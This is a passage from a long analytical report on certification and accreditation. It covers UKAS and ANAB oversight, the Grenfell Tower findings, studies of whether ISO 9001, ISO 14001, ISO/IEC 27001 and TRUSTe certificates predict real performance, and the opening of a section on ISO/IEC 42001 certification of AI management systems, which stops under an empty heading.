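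The problems at the three companies were exposed by a ministry, an internal data check and a break-in, not by the certifiers. The certifiers withdrew the certificates only after the news was public, when the warning was of little use to buyers.

If the defence is right, it also changes what the certificate is evidence of. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 100 suppliers 60 are sound, 30 are careless and 10 falsify their records. Audits pass all the sound suppliers, catch 24 of the careless ones and catch none of the falsifiers. Of the 76 certified suppliers, 60 are sound, 6 are careless and 10 are dishonest. The buyer's chance of getting a sound supplier rises from 60% to 79%, which is a worthwhile gain. But the chance of getting a dishonest one also rises, from 10% to 13%, because the audits removed most of the careless suppliers but none of the dishonest ones.

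The certificate is therefore most useful to a buyer who trusts a supplier's honesty but is unsure of its competence. A buyer who doubts the supplier's honesty needs other evidence, and might start with Kobe Steel's own check, choosing a few past deliveries and asking for the raw test data behind each report.

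## How accreditation bodies oversee certifiers, and where they failed

Most countries have no state inspectors like those who caught the Chinese certifiers, so they rely on accreditation bodies to oversee certifiers. These bodies can't search an office or impose a fine, and they get most of their income from fees paid by the certifiers they assess.

### From application to withdrawal

ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for accreditation bodies, much as ISO/IEC 17021-1 does for certifiers. A new certifier that wants accreditation for ISO 9001 applies with its procedures and a list of the industries it wants to cover. The accreditation body makes sure it has assessors who know those industries, and then reads the documents.

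Assessors next spend a few days at the certifier's office. They check a sample of client files to see whether the certifier allowed enough audit days, sent competent auditors, and left the certification decision to someone outside the audit team. They also look at how the certifier trains its auditors, handles complaints and guards against conflicts of interest.

Files can't show how an auditor behaves, so the accreditation body also holds witness audits, in which an assessor goes with the certifier's auditors to a client and evaluates their work rather than the client's. At the brass fittings company, the assessor would check whether the auditor picks the orders or accepts the ones the quality manager has laid out, and whether the auditor notices the gauge that is overdue for calibration.

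If the certifier's work does not meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the assessors record a nonconformity, and the certifier has to correct it. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation.

Accreditation runs in cycles of up to five years, and assessors normally return to the site at least every two years. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), part of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, describes a stricter policy at UKAS, whose yearly visits were meant to cover each accredited activity at least once in four years.

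An accreditation body can suspend a certifier that has serious problems. UKAS expects most suspended organisations to recover within three months and allows up to nine in exceptional cases. If they don't recover, UKAS normally withdraws their accreditation, which it can also do if senior managers lack integrity. Certifiers can appeal, and if the first appeal fails, UKAS lets them take the case to a panel of three.

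### What assessors get to see

Suppose a certifier carries out 2,000 audits a year and 10% of them are far too short. An accreditation body that witnesses four randomly chosen audits has a 34% chance of seeing at least one short audit if the auditors behave as usual with an assessor in the room. The chance is presumably lower in practice, because the certifier knows the date in advance and can send its best auditor, who has a strong reason not to cut the audit short while being watched.

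A sample of 30 files has a 96% chance of including at least one of the short audits, but an assessor can detect it from the file only if the auditor recorded the true hours. The Dubai certifier wrote a report on an audit that never happened, and an assessor reading it might well have found nothing wrong.

According to Moore-Bick and colleagues, UKAS had the power to make unannounced visits but rarely did, so organisations nearly always knew when its assessors were coming and could prepare to make a good impression. UKAS also relied on accredited organisations to audit themselves and report their own serious failures, so its oversight depended to a significant extent on their honesty.

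Fees also give an accreditation body a reason to be lenient. UKAS is a not-for-profit company, but it gets most of its money from the organisations it accredits. If it withdraws a certifier's accreditation, it loses a customer and may have to defend an appeal. The certifier's clients also suffer, including those with good management systems. Giving the certifier another six months to improve has almost no downside for the accreditation body unless something goes badly wrong in the meantime, so even an honest assessor could be persuaded to wait.

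### What the sanction lists record

ANAB, an American accreditation body owned by the standards institute ANSI, publishes a list of the accreditations it has withdrawn from management system certifiers. The list has 78 entries, dated from January 2020 to July 2026.

| Reason ANAB gives | Entries |
|---|---|
| Voluntary, with no further explanation | 62 |
| Voluntary, after an acquisition | 10 |
| The accredited programme came to an end | 3 |
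| Scheme requirement | 1 |
| ANAB's decision to stop work in Russia and Belarus | 1 |
| "Financial/Nonconforming" | 1 |

An entry often covers only one standard or programme. SOCOTEC/AJA, for example, has five entries, all from the same day. ANAB marks 15 entries as covering a certifier's whole accreditation, and eight of those followed acquisitions.

The one entry that mentions nonconformity concerns the certifier Graybie, which lost its accreditation in April 2023. ANAB had suspended it six months earlier, giving the reason only as "Financial", so the trouble may have started with unpaid fees rather than bad auditing. In six and a half years, ANAB doesn't appear to have clearly cited lax audits as the reason for withdrawing any certifier's accreditation.

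Many of the voluntary withdrawals must have had innocent reasons. On 30 April 2021, five certifiers, including BSI and DNV, gave up their accreditation for the same programme, presumably because it was closing. A certifier may also drop a standard that too few clients want, or rely on accreditation from another country. EY CertifyPoint, which had certified Equifax, gave up its whole ANAB accreditation in February 2026, and the list does not show why.

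But a certifier may also withdraw "voluntarily" to avoid a sanction. Suppose assessors find that a certifier has been cutting audits short. Correcting this would mean paying for hundreds of extra audit days, and if the certifier refused, it would probably lose its accreditation. If it resigns first, it avoids a public sanction, the accreditation body avoids an appeal, and the withdrawal is listed as "Voluntary". A voluntary suspension can also be a sign of trouble. UKAS uses the term for organisations that are temporarily unable to meet the standard, for instance because key technical staff have left.

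ANAB's list doesn't show how often this happens. One certifier, LSQA, entered voluntary suspension on 1 January 2024 and voluntarily withdrew its whole accreditation on 25 January, which fits a planned exit and a forced one equally well. A column showing whether the certifier had a major nonconformity open on the day it left would remove most of the doubt.

UKAS reports the sanctions it imposes separately from resignations, which makes its figures more useful. UKAS's *Sanctions* records 19 full suspensions from April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since the series began in 2020, but 13 were of medical laboratories and only two were of certification bodies. Over the six and a half years to June 2026, UKAS imposed 183 full suspensions and 92 full withdrawals. Certification bodies of all kinds, including those that certify products or people, accounted for eight of the suspensions and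 nine of the withdrawals.

UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026), updated on 26 October, lists only one management system certifier that had lost its accreditation in the previous 12 months and one that was under suspension. Over the same period, certifiers resigned at least six accreditations for management system certification. XAIS-PTS gave up one of them four weeks after UKAS suspended its accreditation for testing. The two events may be unrelated, but a buyer has no way to find out.

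### Why so few sanctions

Nine withdrawals in six and a half years is about 1.4 a year. That is roughly the rate one would expect if nearly all certifiers are good, or if many are bad and the accreditation body seldom notices.

The public figures don't show how likely a lenient certifier was to lose its accreditation, because they don't include the number of lenient certifiers. Even if every one of those withdrawals was for lenient auditing, each lenient certifier would have faced a 28% chance of losing its accreditation in a given year if UKAS had five of them on its books at any time, and a chance below 3% if it had 50.

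The difference matters greatly for deterrence. In the earlier worked example, leniency was profitable unless the yearly chance of losing accreditation exceeded one third. Even the higher of these two figures is below that threshold.

A rise in sanctions is just as hard to interpret. The record quarter in 2026 could mean that medical laboratories got worse or that UKAS's assessors got stricter.

There is little evidence from outside the accreditation system, and what exists isn't reassuring. In Dubai, the accreditation body acted only after a newspaper bought a certificate. In Britain, a public inquiry read the accreditation body's files.

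### UKAS and the Grenfell Tower cladding

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread mainly through cladding panels with a plastic core. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certification body for construction products, had issued a certificate for the panels in 2008, and UKAS had accredited the BBA to issue it.

This was product certification. A BBA certificate describes how a particular product performs, based on test results, whereas an ISO 9001 certificate describes how a company runs itself. The BBA worked to a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, but UKAS supervised it much as it supervises management system certifiers, with announced visits and samples of files, and on the same financial terms. Assessors arguably had the easier task with the BBA, because they could check the statements in a certificate against the test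 reports behind them, and ISO 9001 files seldom contain such definite evidence.

Moore-Bick and colleagues found that, under its own programme, UKAS should have assessed the BBA's certification of wall and cladding products at least every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it did so only once, in 2009. When UKAS assessed the BBA's work, it tended to check whether staff had followed the steps in the contract with the manufacturer. For the panels used on the tower, the contract only listed headings such as "behaviour under fire", so an assessor couldn't tell what the BBA's staff were supposed to have done or whether they had done it.

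UKAS's reliance on certifiers to report their own problems also failed. In 2014 the BBA learned that its certificate for another product, an insulation board, contained a very serious misstatement about fire performance. It did not tell UKAS or record the problem where an assessor would find it.

The visits after the fire are more damning, because by then UKAS knew which certificate to examine. In July 2017 its assessors required changes to the statements about using the panels on buildings over 18 metres high and to the name of the certificate holder, both of which the BBA had already spotted. The assessors declared that suitable test data supported the certificate. They missed that the fire classifications covered the panels only when riveted flat, not when folded into the hanging "cassettes" used on the tower. They also had letters on file in which the manufacturer negotiated the certificate's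 wording with the BBA, but didn't question them.

The lead assessor on these visits had worked for the BBA until 2012, and UKAS had assessed some of the assessor's cladding work during its single visit in 2009. UKAS policy required only a two-year gap between working for a body and assessing it, so UKAS saw no obstacle to the appointment. The Inquiry called the appointment unwise and the assessment too lenient.

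UKAS did no better with BRE, the laboratory that ran large-scale fire tests on cladding systems. UKAS planned to witness a test every year from 2011 to 2016 but witnessed only one, in 2016. Its assessors repeatedly criticised BRE's internal audits from 2012 onwards, and each time UKAS accepted improvements that didn't last.

In May 2021 a UKAS assessor found weaknesses in BRE's paperwork and internal audits, and advised that suspension might be justified if they recurred. BRE objected. UKAS withdrew the report and issued a milder one without consulting the assessor, then withdrew that too and left the matter to the next routine assessment. The same assessor conducted that assessment in July and August and made numerous adverse findings.

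The Inquiry accepted that UKAS took its role seriously and that some trust is unavoidable, since nobody can watch everything an accredited organisation does. But it objected that UKAS "left a great deal to trust". It also thought UKAS's powers were surprisingly limited. UKAS can suspend or withdraw accreditation, but a certifier that finds the scrutiny unwelcome can operate without accreditation if its customers accept that.

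These findings cover two organisations in one industry, and the Inquiry looked at them because people had died. UKAS may have overseen ISO 9001 certifiers better, but habits such as announcing visits and accepting superficial corrections were probably not confined to construction.

### The BBA loses its accreditation for now

UKAS suspended all of the BBA's accreditations on 26 February 2026, including those for management system certification, product certification, inspection and testing. The public evidence suggests that the reason was something other than a late response to Grenfell.

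The BBA (2026) says the dispute is about its corporate structure. In July 2025 it moved its business into a new company limited by shares to attract outside investors, while the old company still held the accreditation. A UKAS desktop assessment in September recommended transferring the accreditation to the new company, but UKAS refused the transfer in December. In February the same team made an unannounced visit, and the suspension followed. The BBA says its structure had not changed between July and February.

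If that is right, the desktop assessment and the visit led to opposite conclusions about the same arrangements. The visit may have uncovered something the documents didn't show. UKAS may also have changed its mind about what it already knew, since it had refused the transfer two months before the visit.

*UKAS and BBA Release Statements Updating Industry on Suspension* (2026), published by the roofing contractors' trade body NFRC, quotes the BBA as saying that UKAS has raised no concerns about the BBA's technical competence. UKAS has neither confirmed nor denied this. UKAS's *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension* (2026) says that its contracts forbid it to publish the reasons for a suspension, and adds only that it doesn't suspend anyone over minor administrative or procedural matters.

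The BBA has appealed against both the refusal and the suspension. UKAS had said the suspension could last until 25 November 2026 at the latest. That day, UKAS reported that the BBA was still working to address the findings.

The suspension is some evidence that UKAS will act against a large and well-known certifier despite the fees and the disruption. It doesn't show that UKAS has become better at detecting poor certification, because outsiders don't know what its assessors found. During the suspension, the BBA can't issue new accredited certificates, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire. Builders who hold them have to decide whether to trust them without knowing why UKAS suspended the BBA.

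### How UKAS sees its role

UKAS says accreditation gives the market confidence that certifiers are competent, impartial and honest. It doesn't make UKAS responsible for running them. When the BBA falls short of the standard, the BBA has to work out what to change, and UKAS then judges whether the change is enough.

UKAS reports doing 37,000 assessment days a year across nearly 3,000 accreditations, an average of a little over 12 days each. That is far more attention than most certified companies get from their auditors. But the number of days varies widely between accreditations, and 12 days isn't much for a certifier with several thousand clients.

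UKAS argues that confidentiality lets certifiers be open during assessments. The argument has some merit, because a certifier that expected every nonconformity to be published would tell UKAS assessors as little as possible. But in 2014 UKAS needed the BBA to be open and it wasn't, even though confidentiality was guaranteed. UKAS has since amended its standard terms so that confidentiality no longer applies to fraud or to risks to health and safety. Where it can, it still shares the details only with regulators and government departments.

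In its closing statement to the Inquiry, UKAS conceded that its systems needed improvement. When the final report came out, UKAS said it had already put the important lessons into practice. Some of the changes, such as the new contract terms, are easy to verify. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether assessors have become more sceptical, although their unannounced visit to the BBA is a kind of check they rarely made before.

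### One accreditation body or several

Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 requires each EU member state that has accreditation to use a single non-profit national body, and it bars these bodies from competing with one another. The concern is the same as with New York's car testing stations. If certifiers could choose between accreditation bodies, they might choose the least demanding one, and the others would have to relax their standards or lose business.

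The United States has no such rule. ANAB competes with other private organisations, including the International Accreditation Service, and a certifier that dislikes one can apply to another. Competition may lower fees, speed up service and encourage accreditation bodies to develop expertise in new fields, such as AI, before their rivals do. But it also adds a second conflict of interest, because certifiers choose and pay their accreditation body just as clients choose and pay their certifier.

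Oversight can also fail under a European-style monopoly. UKAS had no domestic competitor during the years the Inquiry examined, so competition can't explain why it missed its own deadlines or softened its report on BRE. A monopoly may have less reason to hurry, because dissatisfied customers can't switch to another accreditor. It also still depends on their fees, and they can give up accreditation where it is voluntary.

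Certifiers also use accreditation bodies in other countries. ANAB's withdrawal list includes certifiers from China, Peru and Turkey, and a certifier in Seoul resigned its UKAS accreditation in June 2026. Because of the recognition arrangement, a certifier outside the EU can shop around for an accreditation body even if its own country has only one.

The single-body rule seems better, mainly because it removes one obvious temptation. Comparing the sanction records can't settle this because ANAB and UKAS count different things, and a study that followed the same certifiers under both systems would be hard to arrange.

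### Who assesses the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies assess one another through peer evaluation. A team from other accreditation bodies visits the office of the body under review, reads its files and goes along to some of its assessments. These can include witness audits, where the evaluators watch an assessor observe a certifier's auditor at work. The team reports to a committee of the regional group, which decides whether the body may join or stay in the recognition arrangement.

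EA, the European group, evaluated UKAS this way in 2021. According to a favourable account on TheBigRedGuide, a fire safety trade website, the team raised a few nonconformities, found no systematic risks, and recommended that UKAS keep its status. In the same year, UKAS withdrew its own assessor's critical report on BRE.

The two verdicts could both be right, since the evaluators sampled from all of UKAS's work as it stood in 2021, while the Inquiry spent years on two of its customers and looked mostly at the period before the fire. But the comparison suggests that peer evaluation misses the same kinds of problems as the assessments it is meant to check, because the evaluators come on an agreed date, see a sample, and work mainly from the records of the body they are evaluating.

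They also have reasons to be lenient. An evaluator's own employer will be reviewed in a few years, quite possibly by someone from the body now being evaluated. Expulsion would also be drastic. If an accreditation body with 100 certifiers lost its recognition, and each certifier had 1,000 clients, 100,000 certificates would lose their international standing, most of them through no fault of the companies that held them.

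UKAS came close to losing its membership of EA because of Brexit, not Grenfell. EA's rules required members to come from the EU, EFTA (a smaller European trade bloc) or a candidate country, so the United Kingdom no longer qualified after it left the EU. According to TheBigRedGuide, EA revised the rules at the end of 2021, and UKAS stayed.

Accreditation mills avoid peer evaluation by not applying for it, and they operate without any assessor visits. Setting up a mill takes little more than a company with an official-sounding name, a logo and a website with a register of "accredited" certifiers. The owner can then accredit their own certification body, and can also create an association of such bodies so that the accreditation appears internationally recognized.

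The sanctions discussed above don't affect these businesses, because UKAS can only withdraw accreditations it has granted and Global ACI can only expel its own members. The EU's rule does make them easier to recognise. A buyer in Munich who sees an unfamiliar accreditation logo on a German certificate can ask why it isn't from DAkkS, the country's only national accreditation body. The US has several accreditation bodies, so a buyer in Texas has to look up whether an unfamiliar one belongs to the recognition arrangement.

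## What certificates predict about performance

There are many ways to get a certificate without deserving it, so certificates might be worthless. Researchers can test this without reading audit files, by checking whether certified companies perform better than uncertified ones.

### Who applies for certification

If certified metalworking firms ship fewer defective parts than other firms, certification may have made them better, or they may have been better all along and applied because they could pass an audit with little extra work. Researchers call this problem selection, and every study of certificates has to deal with it.

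Selection is less of a problem for a buyer than for a government deciding whether to subsidise certification. The heating company that buys brass fittings wants to know whether a certified supplier is a safer choice. If good firms apply and bad ones don't, the certificate helps the company even if it changed nothing at the supplier. The government needs to know whether certification itself improves performance.

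Selection can also make certification look less effective than it is. If mostly companies with the most to fix apply, certification could improve every one of them and still leave them performing worse than companies that didn't apply.

### ISO 9001 and company growth

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. To address selection, it matched companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among surviving companies, sales and employment grew faster at the adopters.

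Matching can only remove differences that appear in the data. Two firms might each have 40 employees and the same sales history, but one owner plans to expand and gets a certificate because new customers will ask for it, while the other plans to retire. The first firm will probably grow faster and last longer, with or without ISO 9001.

A bigger problem is that survival, sales and employment don't measure quality, so they are poor evidence of whether the certificates were deserved. If the heating company buys only from certified suppliers, the fittings company wins the contract by having a certificate, even if somebody made up its calibration records. An undeserved certificate could therefore raise sales as much as a deserved one, at least until customers noticed the difference.

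The findings on survival are still useful to some buyers. A manufacturer that will need the same fitting in five years has good reason to care whether its supplier will still exist, but it can't use these findings to predict whether the fitting will leak.

### ISO 14001 and pollution

Pollution is a better test, because showing customers a certificate doesn't reduce a factory's emissions. American factories also have to report their toxic chemical releases to a public register, although they supply the figures themselves.

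Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, used such data for more than 3,000 facilities classed as major sources of air pollution under US law. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did. The result held after the researchers accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that cleaner or dirtier facilities were more likely to seek certification.

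*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, the companion paper by Potoski and Prakash, covers 3,709 facilities, 151 of which had a certificate by December 2001. It measures the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in breach of air pollution rules. To account for selection, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to get certified, based on its size, past emissions, inspections, past breaches and state laws. They then compared the facilities' compliance, correcting for unmeasured factors that might have influenced both certification and compliance.

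The average facility was in breach 11.4% of the time, or 2.7 months out of 24. The researchers estimated that certification reduced this by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months. The effect is large, but only 151 facilities had certificates, and the margin of error runs from a reduction of about a week to one of almost three and a half months.

The correction also depends on an assumption that is hard to check. It works best with a factor that affects compliance only by affecting whether a facility gets certified. The researchers chose past emissions, arguing that US clean air rules mostly specify equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution. But a facility that emits more may also have more equipment that can fall out of compliance. The researchers found much the same result when they allowed emissions to affect compliance directly, though the correction then relies on an assumption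 about how the unmeasured influences are distributed. Some facilities may also have been certified only towards the end of the two years, so part of the difference could predate certification.

Facilities with higher emissions were generally more likely to get certified, as were those inspected more often. Facilities with a mixed compliance record were more likely to get certified than those that had always or never complied. In this sample at least, certification didn't simply attract the best performers.

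This may help explain a disagreement in the research. King and colleagues (2005) studied 7,899 American factories and found no significant link between ISO 14001 and superior environmental performance. They compared each factory's emissions with the level predicted for it, whereas the *Covenants* paper measured the change in emissions. Suppose certified factories cut their emissions from 120 units to 100, while the others cut theirs from 100 to 95. The certified factories improved much more but still pollute more. A buyer who relied on the certificate to find the cleanest supplier would choose wrongly.

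### Sixteen studies with measured impacts

*Greener standards, cleaner production* (2025) reviews 16 earlier studies of ISO 14001 that used measured environmental impacts and calls their results mixed and inconclusive. Sorting the studies by method makes the results look a little more favourable.

| Result for certified plants or companies | Simple comparisons | Studies that adjusted for other differences |
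|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 7 |
| Mixed | 0 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 4 | 2 |
| Worse | 0 | 1 |

The four simple comparisons that found no difference each covered between 72 and 126 plants or companies. One of them, Baek (2018), compared 22 certified facilities in South Korea with 52 uncertified ones. By a rough calculation, a comparison of that size would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the Gujarat audit reform, which reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Its failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

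But adjusting for other differences doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. Two of the South Korean studies used ISO 9001 certification to help separate the effect of ISO 14001 from selection, and their conclusions are hard to reconcile. Sam and Song (2022) found that ISO 14001 certification reduced carbon dioxide emissions at 367 companies, while Jeong and Lee (2022) found that it made 2,690 plants less energy-efficient. The method works only if ISO 9001 has no effect of its own on pollution or energy use, which is doubtful because a factory that wastes less material will probably use less energy too.

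The 2025 study also includes its own results for 512 multinational companies outside the service sector from 2013 to 2022. As companies adopted ISO 14001 more widely, they used less energy per unit of output, emitted less greenhouse gas per unit of energy, and got a larger share of their energy from renewable sources. Emissions per unit of non-renewable energy didn't clearly fall.

The researchers controlled for each company's past performance and for lasting differences between companies, which removes much of the selection bias. But a new chief executive who cares about the climate might certify 20 more factories and sign a wind power contract in the same year, and the researchers would then attribute some of the contract's effect to the certificates. Large multinationals are also unlikely to buy from a certificate mill, so the findings may not apply to a small supplier with a certificate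 from an unfamiliar certifier.

ESG News' *ISO Sets New Global Standard for Environmental Performance* reports research linking a 1% rise in ISO 14001 certifications to a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. This is much weaker evidence than the company studies. Economies adopting cleaner technology may be gaining certificates at the same time, and a figure based on GDP can't show whether the certified companies made the cuts. All the studies here concern editions of the standard that predate the one ISO published in 2026.

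### What managers say about their own systems

Most research on ISO 14001 doesn't measure pollution. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the 94 papers that met its quality standards, out of 2,796 potentially relevant ones. In 81% of the 94, the evidence on environmental impact consisted of people's perceptions, and only 14% used databases of environmental impacts. The respondents were mostly environmental managers, who often run the system they are rating. Only 17% of the papers dealt with the risk that respondents would give flattering answers.

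The results were largely positive. All 14 papers on regulatory compliance reported a benefit, as did 84% of the 19 papers on waste and 63% of those on air pollution. Only two of the six papers on water pollution found an improvement. These totals don't separate out the papers that relied on opinions, so we can't tell whether those were more favourable.

The research also underrepresents some of the countries with the most certificates. Close to half of the papers concerned the United States, Spain or Canada, which together had less than 8% of the world's certificates. China and Japan had nearly 43% of the certificates but only 19% of the papers. The average result across these papers could look good even if most certificates in some large markets were bought from certificate mills.

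A later meta-analysis, *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020), found a positive effect on average. It statistically combined the results of 53 studies of ISO 14001 and EMAS, the EU's environmental management scheme, covering 182,926 companies in total. Two of the co-authors, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, had also carried out the interviews on fake certificates in China, so they weren't inclined to believe in certification. Still, pooling doesn't remove a bias that the studies share.

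The effect was stronger for companies that had held their certificates longer. These companies may have improved with practice, or companies that never used their systems may have stopped paying for certificates, leaving the more committed ones.

### When the wrong companies apply

The studies of American factories suggest that a certificate can attract some poor performers and still do some good. A study of privacy seals found much worse results.

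In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an American organisation that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited about half a million popular sites. It gave each sign-up form a separate email address to see how much junk mail followed, and used a test machine to install the programs that sites offered and look for spyware. Edelman also looked at sites with a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a competing scheme.

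| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. The gap remained significant when Edelman adjusted for popularity and type of site. It also persisted when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

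The explanation is adverse selection. A site that installs spyware has more to gain from looking respectable than a site people already trust. A careful certifier will refuse the spyware site a seal unless it changes its business, but a certifier that mostly accepts what applicants say about themselves will attract the sites that most need to look good.

A certificate is evidence that a company is good only if good companies are more likely to hold it than bad ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, since about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. The ISO 9001 example with 1,000 suppliers was less extreme, because suppliers with a working system were still somewhat more likely to have a certificate after the mill opened.

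TRUSTe's membership became less trustworthy over time. None of the 61 sites certified in July 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. (This share is lower than the 5.4% in the table because it includes less popular sites.) This comparison depends on the sites not having changed their behaviour since they were certified. Edelman suggests the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit because users were slow to notice the change.

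TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that about 12% of applicants failed to get the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting the study, because a site with a bad privacy policy might fix the policy, earn the seal and keep sending junk mail.

A better defence of TRUSTe is that SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal didn't cover. TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict how many emails a site could send or what adware it could offer. An ISO certifier might say the same when a customer complains about a product. But people who saw the seal probably took it as a general sign of honesty, and few would have read the rules. Edelman discloses in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

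### Does a stricter certifier help?

BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe did. It required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association with its own rules, and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Comparing the two is the closest this evidence comes to a test of strict against lenient certifiers.

The evidence for BBBOnLine is encouraging but weak. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate of 2.5%. Luck alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. According to the paper's text, the good result held among sites with forms or downloads, but the estimate in its table has the opposite sign, and neither result is statistically significant.

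TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000, so the fees don't explain the difference. A fee alone doesn't keep bad companies out, since a dishonest company can pay it as easily as an honest one. To keep them out, a certificate has to be harder to get for companies that don't deserve it. This is true with a strict ISO 9001 auditor, because a factory that has calibrated nothing for years needs months of work to pass. A mill only requires the same few thousand dollars from everyone.

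BBBOnLine was strict but attracted little business. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

Research on ISO 14001 hardly addresses this question. According to the table in *Greener standards, cleaner production*, most of the 16 studies it lists recorded only whether a plant or company was certified. A couple also recorded how long it had been certified or how many of its sites were certified, but none recorded who issued the certificate or whether the issuer was accredited.

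An average effect can obscure the worthless certificates that mills sell. Suppose genuine certification cuts a factory's emissions by 10%, a bought certificate does nothing, and one certificate in five was bought. Researchers would find an average cut of 8% and might reasonably report that ISO 14001 works on average, but a customer relying on one of the bought certificates would have no protection.

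Aravind and Christmann (2011) came closer to separating the two groups by looking at how well facilities implemented ISO 14001. Overall, the certified facilities in their sample performed no better than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented the standard well did perform better, while those that had implemented it poorly did not differ significantly from uncertified facilities. This is what one would expect if decoupling removes the benefit of certification.

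The study covered only 72 American facilities, and good management could explain both the careful implementation and the lower pollution. The study also doesn't help buyers tell the two groups apart, because both have the same certificate.

A larger study should be feasible, because an ISO 14001 certificate names the certifier and American factories publish their emissions. Researchers could match the two and check whether some certifiers' clients cut their pollution less than others'. They would have to account for selection, since a factory that plans to change nothing will probably look for a lenient certifier. But a list of certifiers whose clients perform badly would be useful to buyers whatever the reason.

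### ISO/IEC 27001 and breaches

There is much less evidence for information security. No well-known study seems to have matched certified companies with similar uncertified ones and compared how often each group was breached. Equifax had a certificate and suffered a huge breach, but a single case can't show whether certified companies have more breaches or fewer.

Serious breaches are rare, so a study of whether certification reduces them would have to be large. Suppose 2% of uncertified companies have a serious breach in a given year and certification halves the risk to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to know the scope of each certificate.

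Companies also have to notice a breach before anyone can count it. Suppose 1,000 uncertified companies have 20 breaches and notice 40% of them, while 1,000 certified companies have 10 and notice 80%. Both groups would report eight, so the published figures would show no difference even though the certified companies had half as many breaches. If the certified companies noticed all 10, they would look worse than the uncertified ones.

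Evidence on profits or share prices is also thin, and more of it wouldn't settle the question. The bank that asked the 30-person software company for ISO/IEC 27001 certification will reward it for having the certificate, whether or not anyone follows the written policies. The evidence on sales under ISO 9001 has the same weakness.

### How far to trust each standard

The evidence suggests that an ISO 9001 certificate is a modest sign that a supplier will survive and grow, at least in a market like California's. But the evidence doesn't justify accepting a certified supplier's products without inspecting them.

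The record is better for ISO 14001. Certification probably reduces pollution on average, so it seems wrong to call these certificates worthless in general. But the improvement seems to depend on whether a company uses its environmental management system, so a buyer who wants a clean supplier should ask for emissions figures rather than assume that a certified factory pollutes less than an uncertified one.

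The available evidence doesn't show whether companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001 are more secure than others, or by how much. A buyer with sensitive data has to rely on more direct evidence, such as a recent penetration test of the system that will hold the data.

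## Certification of AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have studied whether certified companies do better than others. ISO published the standard in December 2023, and AWS, which announced its certificate in November 2024, won't finish its first three-year certification cycle until late 2027. For now, the best way to judge an AI certificate is to look at what the company had to do to get it and what rules its auditor had to follow.

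### What a company has to do

The standard follows much the same pattern as ISO/IEC 27001. Suppose the 30-person software company now sells a model that ranks job applications and runs a chatbot on its help page. It first decides which activities its AI management system will cover and what its role is, since a company that builds AI has more to control than one that only uses it. Its managers then approve an AI policy that sets out the company's aims and commitments.

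The company then does a risk assessment, in which it lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each problem is, and decides what to do about it. For the ranking model, an obvious risk is that it learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants from certain groups. The company chooses its own method and decides how much risk it will accept.

The company also has to carry out an impact assessment, which has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001. The assessment considers how the AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, whether it is used as intended or misused. A company thinking mainly about its own risks could easily overlook an applicant whom the model ranks too low, because the applicant isn't its customer and may never learn that the model exists.

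Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which cover matters such as the origin and quality of training data, testing, event logs, information for users, and suppliers. As under ISO/IEC 27001, the company records its choice of controls in a Statement of Applicability. A company that only uses other companies' AI can reasonably leave out the controls on development, but the software company would struggle to justify leaving out testing.

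### What the auditor doesn't test

A certificate doesn't show how often a model is wrong. The standard sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't list dangerous abilities that a model must not have. Companies choose their own measures and pass marks.

If the software company requires its model to agree with experienced recruiters on 70% of applications, the auditor checks that someone ran the test and that the model passed. A good auditor would also ask how 70% fits with the impact assessment. But a competitor that required 90% would get the same certificate.

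The auditor may not see the model. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, and the clause reproduced in NABCB's checklist gives source code and raw data as examples. If the certification body decides it can still audit the management system adequately, it can go ahead without the withheld material. That is often reasonable, because an auditor rarely needs source code to check who approved a release. It is harder to see how an auditor could check the controls on data quality without looking at any data.

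### What the scope leaves out

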